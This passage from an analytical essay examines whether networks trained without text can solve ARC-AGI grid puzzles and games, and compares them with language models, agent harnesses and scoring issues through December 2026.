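This design contains a lot of human knowledge. Liao and Gu built the network on the assumption that a puzzle's logic stays the same if someone swaps its colours, rotates or reflects it, or reorders its examples. They also gave the network separate places to store facts about rows, columns, colours, directions and examples, which is why a table of colours and directions takes so few bits.

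The network also has some built-in operations. One shifts a grid by a single cell in any of eight directions. Another, the cumulative maximum, carries the highest value so far along a line of cells, so information can travel across the whole grid. Liao and Gu call the design "heavily engineered". They used the public training puzzles to help choose it, although CompressARC itself never trains on those puzzles.

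Its successes and failures reflect these choices. It can usually continue a pattern over a short distance, but not a long one. In a puzzle that required extending a pattern from the edge to the centre, it got the first part right and then guessed the rest.

It is also unclear how much the compression objective contributes. Using only the puzzle being solved, Vision ARC solved 35.5% of the evaluation puzzles by ordinary training on augmented examples, and Vakde's network solved 20%. These networks get similar assumptions about colours and symmetry from their augmentations, while CompressARC has them built into its structure. The U-Net's near-total failure shows that training on a single puzzle isn't enough, but comparing it with CompressARC doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of the human assumptions in CompressARC's design.

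In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience but extensive priors. It is strong evidence that a machine can infer some abstract rules from two or three examples without having learned from text or other puzzles, but much weaker evidence that compression alone can produce this ability, because people supplied the concepts that made the right rules short.

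## How language models solve the same puzzles

Unlike CompressARC, language models get most of their concepts from human text and code. Progress was slow at first, but the best models now solve nearly all the grid puzzles, including the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2.

### From GPT-3 to the 2026 contest

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

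o3 was a reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained by reward to write long chains of thought before answering. GPT-3 and GPT-4o had also learned from an enormous amount of human text, so pretraining on text clearly wasn't enough by itself.

Scores fell almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, o3 at medium effort scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as probably noise. That year's contest winner, a team called NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private puzzles at about $0.20 each. Chollet and colleagues attribute much of this result to test-time training and large numbers of computer-generated practice puzzles. NVARC's system also included components based on TRM, so it combined a language model with a kind of network that can work without words.

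Commercial models then improved quickly, though not all of them did. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | October | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | August | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
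| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% |

For comparison, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the average person's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 at 60%. Ten models have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. Perhaps they all fail on the same few puzzles because those puzzles are ambiguous or contain mistakes.

The yearly contest is harder than these tests in one way, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private puzzles. Four teams had passed it when ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

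We would need to know what Chen's system learned from before using its result to compare language models with wordless networks. Faisal doesn't name the model behind it, and neither does EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning solutions are open source, so this should be easy to find out, but until then the 91.25% isn't evidence for either side. Tufa Labs had used a language model at least once. According to ARC Prize, its mid-year entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest used Qwen 3.6 27B to write code that played the games.

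Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than twice URM's 16%, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. If the network's training data contained no language, its score would be the best by a model trained without language, but Faisal doesn't describe the data.

### Writing a program for each puzzle

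Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22 on the same leaderboard, certainly uses a model trained on text. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, as a group of agents. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. As Frieder describes it, the system solves a puzzle as follows:

1. Several agents start on the puzzle independently, each in its own workspace.
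2. Each agent writes a program that should turn any input grid into the right output.
3. The agent tests its program.
4. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed outputs.

The invented 3-by-3 puzzle from earlier shows what this involves. Here are three rules that an agent might try, with a line of Python for each and the result of running it on the two demonstration pairs:

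```
Rule                     Python                                      Pair 1   Pair 2

Turn clockwise           [list(c) for c in zip(*grid[::-1])]         right    wrong
Flip left to right       [r[::-1] for r in grid]                     right    right
Swap the outer columns   [r[-1:] + r[1:-1] + r[:1] for r in grid]    right    right
```

Human text helps a language model most in choosing which rules to try. The model's training data contains many descriptions and programs in which people turn, flip and swap things, so it tries these ideas early. The winning programs of 2020 had much less guidance in their search. With 256 operations to choose from, there are 4.3 billion ways to put four in sequence, nearly all of them useless.

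Code provides the checking, which requires no knowledge of language. Running the first program shows that the clockwise turn is wrong, whereas a model that only reasoned about the turn might wrongly conclude that it fits. Code also applies a rule without slips. A model that writes a 30-by-30 grid one cell at a time has to get 900 cells right. Even if it is 99.9% reliable on each cell and its errors are independent, it will get at least one cell wrong in about 59% of such grids.

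The programming language, Python, is also a human invention, and the model learned to use it from millions of programs that people wrote. In Chollet's terms, Frieder's agents acquire through pretraining much of what CompressARC's designers built in by hand.

Testing on the demonstration pairs can't always identify the rule. Flipping a grid left to right has the same effect as swapping its outer columns when the grid is three columns wide. Programs for both rules therefore pass, and both give the right answer to this puzzle's test input, but they would give different answers if the test grid had five columns. Using several independent agents helps in such cases, because the refiner can tell from their disagreement that the examples fit more than one rule.

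Jeremy Berman's solver, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, writes its rules in English instead. The language model Grok 4 first generates 30 sets of instructions. If none works perfectly, it revises each of the best five separately, and if that also fails, it uses the best five together to write five new ones. It tries at most 40 sets in total. A language model has to carry out the English instructions, which reintroduces the risk of mistakes. But English can easily express rules that are awkward to program, such as "complete the broken shape".

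Running code helps models that can already solve many puzzles by thinking in words. In Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), letting models run code while they reasoned raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. The puzzles were public, so the gains are more informative than the scores.

Frieder also had to fit the model onto the contest's hardware. Its 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the four available graphics cards hold 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialized sub-networks and stored most of the remaining weights in three bits each. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design, training and how the model ran, rather than to any single component. The result of 87.22 therefore shows what a text-trained model can do with good tools, but doesn't measure how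 much of the ability came from text.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to produce the examples, which makes it much harder to succeed by testing programs on them. The games also don't indicate which cells form an object or which object the player controls. ARC Prize says the games test the ability to explore, model how a game works, set goals, and plan.

Frieder's agents for these games try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can still read after earlier parts of the game have dropped out of the model's input. No weights change during play. An agent's file might look like this invented one:

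```
Confirmed   Action 1 moves the red block up one cell.
Rejected    The yellow square is the goal.
To test     The door opens when the block covers the blue mark.
```

Language is useful here because a dozen words can record what the agent learned from many screens, each a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 cells. With this method, Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56% on the private games. The grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed.

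The official measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, squares a player's efficiency, so someone who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the human baseline each time would score only 48%. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored about that much. By that estimate, a system that scores 50% plays about as well as the average tester, not half as well.

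### What the harness changes

A harness is the software around a language model that supplies memory, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI found that the harness ARC Prize had used for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

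The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than about 42 screens at once. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

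ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It now also reports results with a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its own company's memory features. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it saved. With OpenAI's adapter it scored 99.9%. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, largely because a model that retains its reasoning has less to redo.

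Later models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's highest listed scores with standard-harness scores from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. But to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, it makes more sense to let it remember its earlier reasoning, as people can. Retained reasoning and compaction give the system no information about the games, and ChatGPT uses both.

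Other harnesses supply more than memory. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent has to state a prediction each time it acts, so every few moves test a prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games this way. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and plan with it. Their 99% score was somewhat inflated because whenever a game scored below 80, the system replayed it with a different model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

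In these systems, people told the model to form hypotheses, make predictions and check them. GPT-6 Astra seems to need less of this guidance. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. With the adapter, it needed no special instructions to model games, though it may have learned to do so from similar exercises in post-training.

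### Practice on similar puzzles

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde advises readers to ignore language models, along with solvers that use a lot of synthetic data, when using ARC to judge how efficiently a system learns from data. Language models may also owe their high scores to post-training on many similar puzzles, in which case the scores would reflect practice more than general reasoning.

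There is good evidence that models have practised on these puzzles. OpenAI trained the early version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles, although its researchers said that these were a tiny fraction of the training data. ARC Prize later found that models sometimes referred to digits by the right colours in their reasoning, such as green for 3, even though its prompt presents the puzzles as grids of digits and does not say which colour each digit stands for. The models must have learned this code from ARC material. For one of the entries in each contest, Frieder also used rewards to train the model on records of its own attempts.

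The differences among language models support the same conclusion. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL solves fewer ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than several small wordless networks do, at least on the public set, while Qwen3.8-27B solves 87.5%. Both models learned from human text. Differences in design and reasoning length may explain some of the gap, but differences in post-training are another obvious possible cause.

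Private test sets solve only part of this problem, because a model that has never seen the answers may still have practised on 100,000 puzzles of the same kind. Similarly, a pupil who has worked through every past exam paper hasn't cheated, but the mark is weaker evidence of how well the pupil would handle a new subject.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better check because its format is new, with games instead of grid puzzles. When it came out in March 2026, the best verified model scored 0.51%, a month after Symbolica's system had passed 85% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Skill at grid puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the games, though the low score was partly due to the harness that deleted reasoning. Some models still show the gap. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

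The leading models closed the gap within six months. They may have become better at learning in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar games, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. A new format is therefore most informative when it first appears. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas as well as applying known ones.

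Scores on public games call for more caution than scores on hidden ones. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents another solver that writes programs, acknowledges that its tools may have adapted indirectly to the public games and calls the private set the decisive test. This is less of a concern for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which was on semi-private games.

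Language models and wordless models both practise on such puzzles, and the wordless models train on nothing else. The important difference is that language models can also prove theorems and write software, which practice on coloured grids can't explain, while Vision ARC can only solve puzzles.

### Do models find the intended rule?

A model can produce the right grid by following a different rule from the one the puzzle's author intended, such as swapping the outer columns of the invented puzzle. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using the simpler puzzles of ConceptARC. They asked reasoning models for the rule as well as the output grid, and people judged whether the rule captured the intended idea.

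When the puzzles came as text, the best models gave about as many correct grids as people, but the rules they gave relied on superficial shortcuts much more often. When the puzzles came as pictures, the models' grids were much worse, but many of their rules were still right, so they had often recognized the idea but failed to apply it. A score based only on grids can overrate a model's grasp of the rules when the puzzles are text and underrate it when they are pictures. These models are now more than a year old, so the proportions have probably changed, but the reason for asking about rules still applies.

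Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues had earlier tested whether language models need familiar symbols. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), they gave ARC puzzles to models that had no special training on them, then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the invented puzzle, every 0 might become "lamp" and every 2 "seven". The models solved only a small share of the original puzzles, but they kept part of this ability after the change. They must have been responding partly to the arrangement of the tokens, since the meanings of the words were no help. So pretraining on text can produce some skill with patterns unrelated to what the text is about, much as pretraining on cellular automata did for Lee and colleagues' networks.

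*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even a perfect score on the grid puzzles would show mastery of only a very specific kind of problem. Each puzzle has a single correct answer, which the solver can reach without exploring, by finding the simplest rule that fits the examples. Many real problems have no single right answer, and gathering the relevant facts is often the hardest part.

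ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses both worries, because players have to gather their own evidence and a wrong rule has consequences. A system that believes a door opens after five moves, when it actually opens once a block reaches a blue mark, may get through one level by luck but will waste actions when the next level puts the mark somewhere else. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which would be hard using shortcuts that work only by accident. But the games are small, self-contained worlds with definite winning conditions, and they don't test whether a system can decide what is worth achieving when nobody has designed a goal for it to find.

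## What solving puzzles without words shows

Networks that have never trained on a word of text solve about half of the original ARC puzzles. The argument that this makes human text unnecessary for intelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. These networks learned nothing from human language.
2. ARC puzzles test general intelligence.
3. The networks solve the puzzles by learning their rules.
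4. General intelligence therefore doesn't need human text.

Chollet and colleagues, who organize ARC, claim only that CompressARC shows a system can solve abstract reasoning tasks without large-scale pretraining. The longer argument is still worth testing because parts of it are sound.

### Wordless is not the same as free of human input

Premise 1 is true. None of the 14 tokens in Vakde's network is a word, and CompressARC receives only a single puzzle. But people shaped what these networks learned in other ways. They wrote the puzzles, chose the concepts, fitted the networks to two-dimensional grids, and decided which changes to a grid leave its rule intact, and so which augmentations to use. Scoring also depends on human judgment, because several rules usually fit the demonstration pairs and only the answer the puzzle's author had in mind counts as correct.

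The choice of concepts matters because the training puzzles show every concept that the evaluation puzzles require. The evaluation therefore tests the networks on new puzzles that use concepts they have already seen.

Still, the amount of human input is tiny. The public training puzzles contain 1,302 demonstration pairs. Even if every grid were as large as the format allows, the pairs would fit into one megabyte:

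1,302 pairs × 2 grids × 900 cells × 3.32 bits ≈ 7.8 million bits

Llama 3's training text takes up about 60 million times as much space. So if human guidance is essential for solving these puzzles, a very small amount can be enough.

Designers can also replace one kind of human input with another. Liao and Gu built knowledge about grids into CompressARC instead of training it on other puzzles. Nobody has removed both the practice puzzles and the specialized design and still scored well. The nearest attempt is probably Liao and Gu's U-Net, which solved almost nothing.

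Chollet and colleagues call TRM, HRM and CompressARC "zero-pretraining" methods, which can obscure this difference. They describe such methods as training a new network on one puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. CompressARC does this, but TRM and HRM learn from hundreds of puzzles at once.

### Does ARC test general intelligence?

Chollet would reject premise 2. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he holds that ARC is meant to test fluid intelligence, which is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Solving the puzzles shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, but it may still lack something else that general intelligence requires.

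Chollet judges general intelligence itself differently, and says it will have arrived when nobody can think of a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark could establish that. Networks that solve puzzles without words are far from meeting this criterion, since Vision ARC, for example, can't take a question about the weather as input.

Whether general intelligence requires success on ARC also depends on how general intelligence is defined. In 2024, GPT-4o solved only 5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but Rothschild already credited language models with domain-general reasoning because they could draw sensible conclusions about tables, birds and people. By Rothschild's definition, success on ARC is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

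*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that wordless puzzles test only one kind of abstraction, about relations among shapes in space. Serious inductive reasoning, as in science, almost always involves stating hypotheses and evidence in language. On this view, people generalize across very different situations by using abstractions they build with the help of language. The concept of a debt, for example, covers a mortgage, an unreturned favour and a week of too little sleep, which have no shape in common.

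If this is right, ARC leaves out the abstractions that text is most likely to supply, so solving it without text can't show that text is unnecessary. However, the objection assumes that such abstractions depend on language, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The same paper raises the concern that leaving language out may make ARC unfair to language models. That concern is much weaker now that ten of them score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

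A system can get a respectable score without a neural network. Case and Danger present AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle well, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than TRM or Vakde's network, and takes about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Case and Danger call this non-trivial fluid intelligence. In Chollet's terms, it may equally show that well-chosen priors can solve some puzzles with very little learning.

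### Did the networks learn the rules?

Premise 3 is partly true. The networks never receive the test answers in training, so they can't have memorized them. A network that gets every cell of a new grid right must have something that works like the rule, at least on that grid. Liao and Gu could see part of the rule in CompressARC's stored numbers.

But the trained network doesn't always infer the rule itself. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM may work like a "neural hash map", in which the puzzle's label retrieves a stored program and the small network runs it. This hypothesis is based on TRM's behavior, not on an inspection of its internal workings. If it is right, TRM's success is still genuine, because the stored program had to come from the puzzle's demonstration pairs. But gradient descent produced that program over many rounds of training, so Premise 3 would be true of the network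 together with its training procedure, and not of the finished network, which can't learn a new rule without more training.

TRM gains a good deal from voting, which also suggests that it has learned some of the rules only approximately. A network that had fully learned a rule would give the same answer however the puzzle was turned or recoloured, so voting would change nothing. TRM's answers to many puzzles must therefore change with their orientation or colours.

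Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck conclude that Vision ARC and its successors, which are fairly shallow networks, can solve a large share of ARC-AGI-1. They rightly caution that the networks' scores don't establish which reasoning mechanisms the individual puzzles require.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the main systems. The first five learned without text, and the last four are language models or use one.

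| System | Training data | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | Public for ARC-AGI-1 |
| TRM | ARC and ConceptARC puzzles, including evaluation demonstrations | 7 million, plus task embeddings | 44.6% | 7.8% | Public |
| Vakde's network | Similar to TRM's | Not given (28 million in first version) | 44% | 7% | Public |
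| Vision ARC | Training puzzles and RE-ARC, then each evaluation puzzle | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% | Public |
| LoopViT | Similar to Vision ARC's | 18 million | 65.8% | 14.2% | Public |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Text, then post-training | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% | Semi-private |
| Kimi K3 | Text, then post-training | 2.8 trillion | 94.5% | 60.4% | Semi-private |
| GPT-6.2 | Text, then post-training | Not given | 98.5% | 95.8% | Semi-private |
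| Frieder's agents | Text, then post-training | 176 billion before compression | Not given | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard |

TRM can reasonably be compared with Vakde's network, Vision ARC with LoopViT, and the three commercial language models with one another. Most other comparisons are misleading because scores on the public puzzles tend to be too high, as HRM's was, and because the wordless networks were trained on very different amounts of data. Frieder reports a score from the contest's public leaderboard, which, despite its name, used semi-private puzzles in 2025.

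Scoring rules can also differ. *LoopSight* (2026), which describes a looped vision transformer, averages the score over a puzzle's test inputs before averaging over puzzles, so a network that solves one of a puzzle's two test inputs earns half a point. Small differences on ARC-AGI-2 mean little in any case, because the scores of TRM, Vakde's network and Vision ARC correspond to between eight and ten of the 120 public puzzles.

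The table leaves out the 76-million-parameter network that Faisal mentions, because its training data is unknown. If that network was trained without text, the gap between wordless networks and language models is smaller than the table suggests.

The wordless networks do much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. TRM, Vakde's network and Vision ARC each score only about a sixth as high, whereas people average around 60% on both versions. Both versions use the same core knowledge, so the drop looks like evidence that the networks had learned tricks that work on easy puzzles. Vakde concludes from a similar drop in language models' scores that they had learned to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason in general, but the same argument applies to Vakde's own network.

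A network could also fall this far if it had learned real rules but applied them unreliably. Suppose that solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were like solving three separate ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row. A network that solves 44% of the easier puzzles would then be expected to get the following share of the harder ones:

0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 9%

This is close to the actual scores of TRM and Vakde's network, but the same calculation predicts 16% for Vision ARC, about twice its actual score. People would fall to 22% if their errors built up in this way, but they score higher, perhaps because they notice and correct their mistakes. Lack of practice may also lower the networks' scores on ARC-AGI-2. The networks in *LoopSight* had trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and encountered the more complex rules of ARC-AGI-2 only in the puzzles they had to solve.

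### From grid puzzles to general intelligence

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still be too broad, because each of these networks can only solve grid puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate copies of TRM for ARC, Sudoku and mazes, and the copy that solves Sudoku is useless on ARC. Similarly, Case and Danger had to make a second version of AlexNot, called AlexNot-ODE, to rediscover differential equations from noisy measurements. Both methods work on several kinds of problem, but only after people have adapted them to each one.

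Domain-general reasoning would require a single system to apply what it learned in one domain to another. For example, a network that trains on recoloured ARC puzzles learns that swapping the colours usually leaves a rule intact. Digits in Sudoku can be swapped in the same way, since a solved grid stays valid if every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 becomes a 3. A person who understands this about colours can easily see that it also holds for digits, but no network trained on puzzles without words has done anything like this.

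The networks that solve these puzzles can infer an abstract rule from a few examples without having learned from text. This refutes one version of the view that language models borrow their reasoning from humans, in which text is necessary for any abstraction. People who hold the view can still say that text is necessary for reasoning across many subjects.

### Must language models owe their ability to text?

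Language models do much better than wordless networks on ARC, and they can do many other things. Their training on text could explain the gap, but so could their far larger number of parameters and their developers' use of more computing power and more post-training.

Learning from text doesn't guarantee a good score. Roye-Azar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with more than 1,000 times as many parameters as TRM, on the public training puzzles. It solved about 2.15% of the evaluation puzzles, while TRM solved 29.25% in a single pass. They kept Llama's training simple, with no extra examples, chains of thought or test-time training, whereas TRM had already learned from the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations. Another language model of the same size reached 53.0% with test-time training. Both language models had learned from enormous amounts of text, so the difference between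 their scores must come mainly from something else.

Scores alone aren't enough to settle this question, because two systems can get the same score by solving different puzzles. Suppose two solvers each get 180 of 400 puzzles right. They might solve the same 180 or have none in common, and if their successes were unrelated, they would share about 81. Real solvers do succeed on different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03%, although on a different set of puzzles. Adding AlexNot wouldn't have helped if it had solved only puzzles that NVARC could also solve.

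Systems can also reach the same grid by different rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models took shortcuts on ConceptARC. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least common colour codes, sorted them as numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. However, for about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify.

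Vakde's network could hardly have used Claude's rule, because each colour is a separate token with no numerical order and the augmentation keeps swapping the colours. It may use other shortcuts.

*PotARCin* reports that a large difference in scores can also be misleading. On the public training puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort produced the right grid 87.6% of the time and Kimi K2.5 63.4% of the time, a difference of 24 points. The models then took five further tests of each rule, called definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. Claude passed all five for 37.6% of the puzzles and Kimi for 38.6%.

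To find out what a system relies on, researchers have to change one thing and see what happens, as Vakde did by removing the task embeddings. Nobody has done the equivalent for text in a leading language model.

### Failures of perception

Vakde takes language models' very low early scores on ARC as evidence that pretraining doesn't produce general reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, propose instead that models failed many of the puzzles because they misperceived the grids. They point out that people also find a puzzle much harder when they see it as rows of digits in brackets.

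One experiment separated perception from reasoning. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description couldn't give away the rule. Then a model tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions included. On Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8.05% to 20.13%.

A second experiment used a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, on ACRE, a test in which the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up.

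| Who describes the pictures | Who reasons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| Nobody | GPT-4o | 93.0% |

With good descriptions, the weaker model did nearly as well as the stronger one, so most of the difference between them on this test was in visual perception.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. This figure probably overstates how much better perception would help, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would also have reasoned badly, they counted only the misreading. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the number of correct answers rose by only seven.

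These experiments used pictures, whereas ARC Prize gives language models the grids as digits. The models are also old, but the newer ones that Beger and colleagues tested had the same weakness and often misjudged even the size of the grid. o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles from text but only 5.6% from pictures. When it could run code to analyse the pictures, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but the right grid for only 29.2%.

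The perception explanation weakens the case against language models, since a model that misreads a puzzle's grid may fail even if it can reason. It also weakens the case for the wordless networks. Their designers supplied much of the perception by giving them two-dimensional positions or a canvas, and the networks' scores fell sharply without this help. If most of the difficulty in many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is reading the grid correctly, solving them is weaker evidence of reasoning.

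The remedy in these experiments was a description in words, which fits Rothschild's view that language supplies ready-made abstractions. But a plain list of shapes, colours and positions might have worked just as well, and a system could produce one without knowing any language.

### Puzzles that nobody wrote

We would learn more from two imaginary experiments than from the scores. In the first, someone trains Vakde's network on millions of puzzles that no person wrote, then lets it adapt to the demonstration pairs of the real evaluation puzzles.

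Deciding how a computer should invent the rules is difficult. If it combines flips, fills and counts, it is still using concepts that people chose. RE-ARC has this problem because its generated examples follow the rules of puzzles that people wrote.

Picking at random from all possible rules wouldn't work either. There are a billion ways to fill a 3-by-3 grid with ten colours, and a rule can assign any of them to each possible input. Two demonstration pairs eliminate nearly all of these rules, but those that remain are divided equally among the billion possible answers to the test, so the demonstrations wouldn't help. Any learner must prefer some rules to others, and to do well on ARC, its preferences must resemble ours.

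The most neutral generator would probably favour short programs in a very simple language, or random local rules like the cellular automata that Lee and colleagues used. If the network still solved about 44% of the ARC puzzles without practising on human puzzles, that would suggest a network can discover concepts such as symmetry and enclosure from simple rules in general. Researchers would still have to repeat the experiment with a less specialized design to check that the concepts hadn't come from the three-dimensional positions.

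If the network solved only about 20%, it would have learned nothing useful from the invented puzzles, because it already gets that score by training on each evaluation puzzle alone. This would suggest that it normally depends on people's choice of puzzles. But failure would be less informative than success, since a different puzzle generator might have worked. Neither result would show whether a network trained without words can reason about anything except grids.

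### Text without reasoning

The second experiment would remove all reasoning from a language model's training text, including proofs, worked solutions, court judgments and computer code, but keep text such as weather reports, descriptions of places and lists of football results. A comparison model would lose the same amount of text chosen at random, because the first model might otherwise do poorly only from having less text to learn from. Both models would then get the same post-training.

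No filter could do this perfectly. "The road was icy. The school bus came an hour late" contains no argument, but the writer put the sentences together because the first explains the second. A filter strict enough to remove such pairs would leave little except lists, so a realistic one would remove only explicit reasoning.

If the filtered model reasoned as well as the other one, it must have learned to do so by predicting facts and events or through post-training, since it had no written arguments to copy. Testing both models before post-training would help to show which. Equally good reasoning would count against the idea that models reason well because people wrote their reasoning down, but not against Rothschild's argument, because the filtered model would still have learned from a language full of human abstractions.

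If the filtered model reasoned much worse, and further training by reward didn't close the gap, written arguments would be an important source of language models' abilities. This result would be the best evidence yet for the borrowing view.

The filtered model might also do worse in law and medicine but equally well on ARC. In that case, even a language model's ability to solve ARC puzzles would not depend on written reasoning, and ARC scores would be a poor guide to what text contributes to its other abilities.

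## Which routes to general intelligence the evidence supports

Nobody has run either experiment, but people are pursuing several routes to general intelligence whose results bear on the same question. The leading AI companies train networks first on text and then with rewards. Sutton and Byrnes expect systems that learn mainly from their own experience to overtake these networks. Karpathy and Vakde hope for a general ability to learn or reason that doesn't depend on storing much knowledge.

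| Route | What its supporters expect | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, then reward | Systems go beyond what people have written | They have in mathematics, but not reliably in open-ended research |
| Chiefly experience | Systems that learn by acting overtake those that start from human examples | This has happened in board games, but not in any broad subject |
| Small reasoning core | Good reasoning needs little stored knowledge | Small networks solve several kinds of puzzle, but each network solves only one kind |

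### Proofs that no text contained

The best evidence for starting with text comes from mathematics done in autumn 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that smooth motion can develop a singularity (a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite) in a finite time.

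A blog post by Willison (2026), also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so it set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after starting.

People dispute how much of the proof's central idea came from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The two had spent almost a year on related problems and put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and didn't get an answer. OpenAI has since said that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If the model did learn from the drafts, the proof could still be new but have taken its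 central idea from them.

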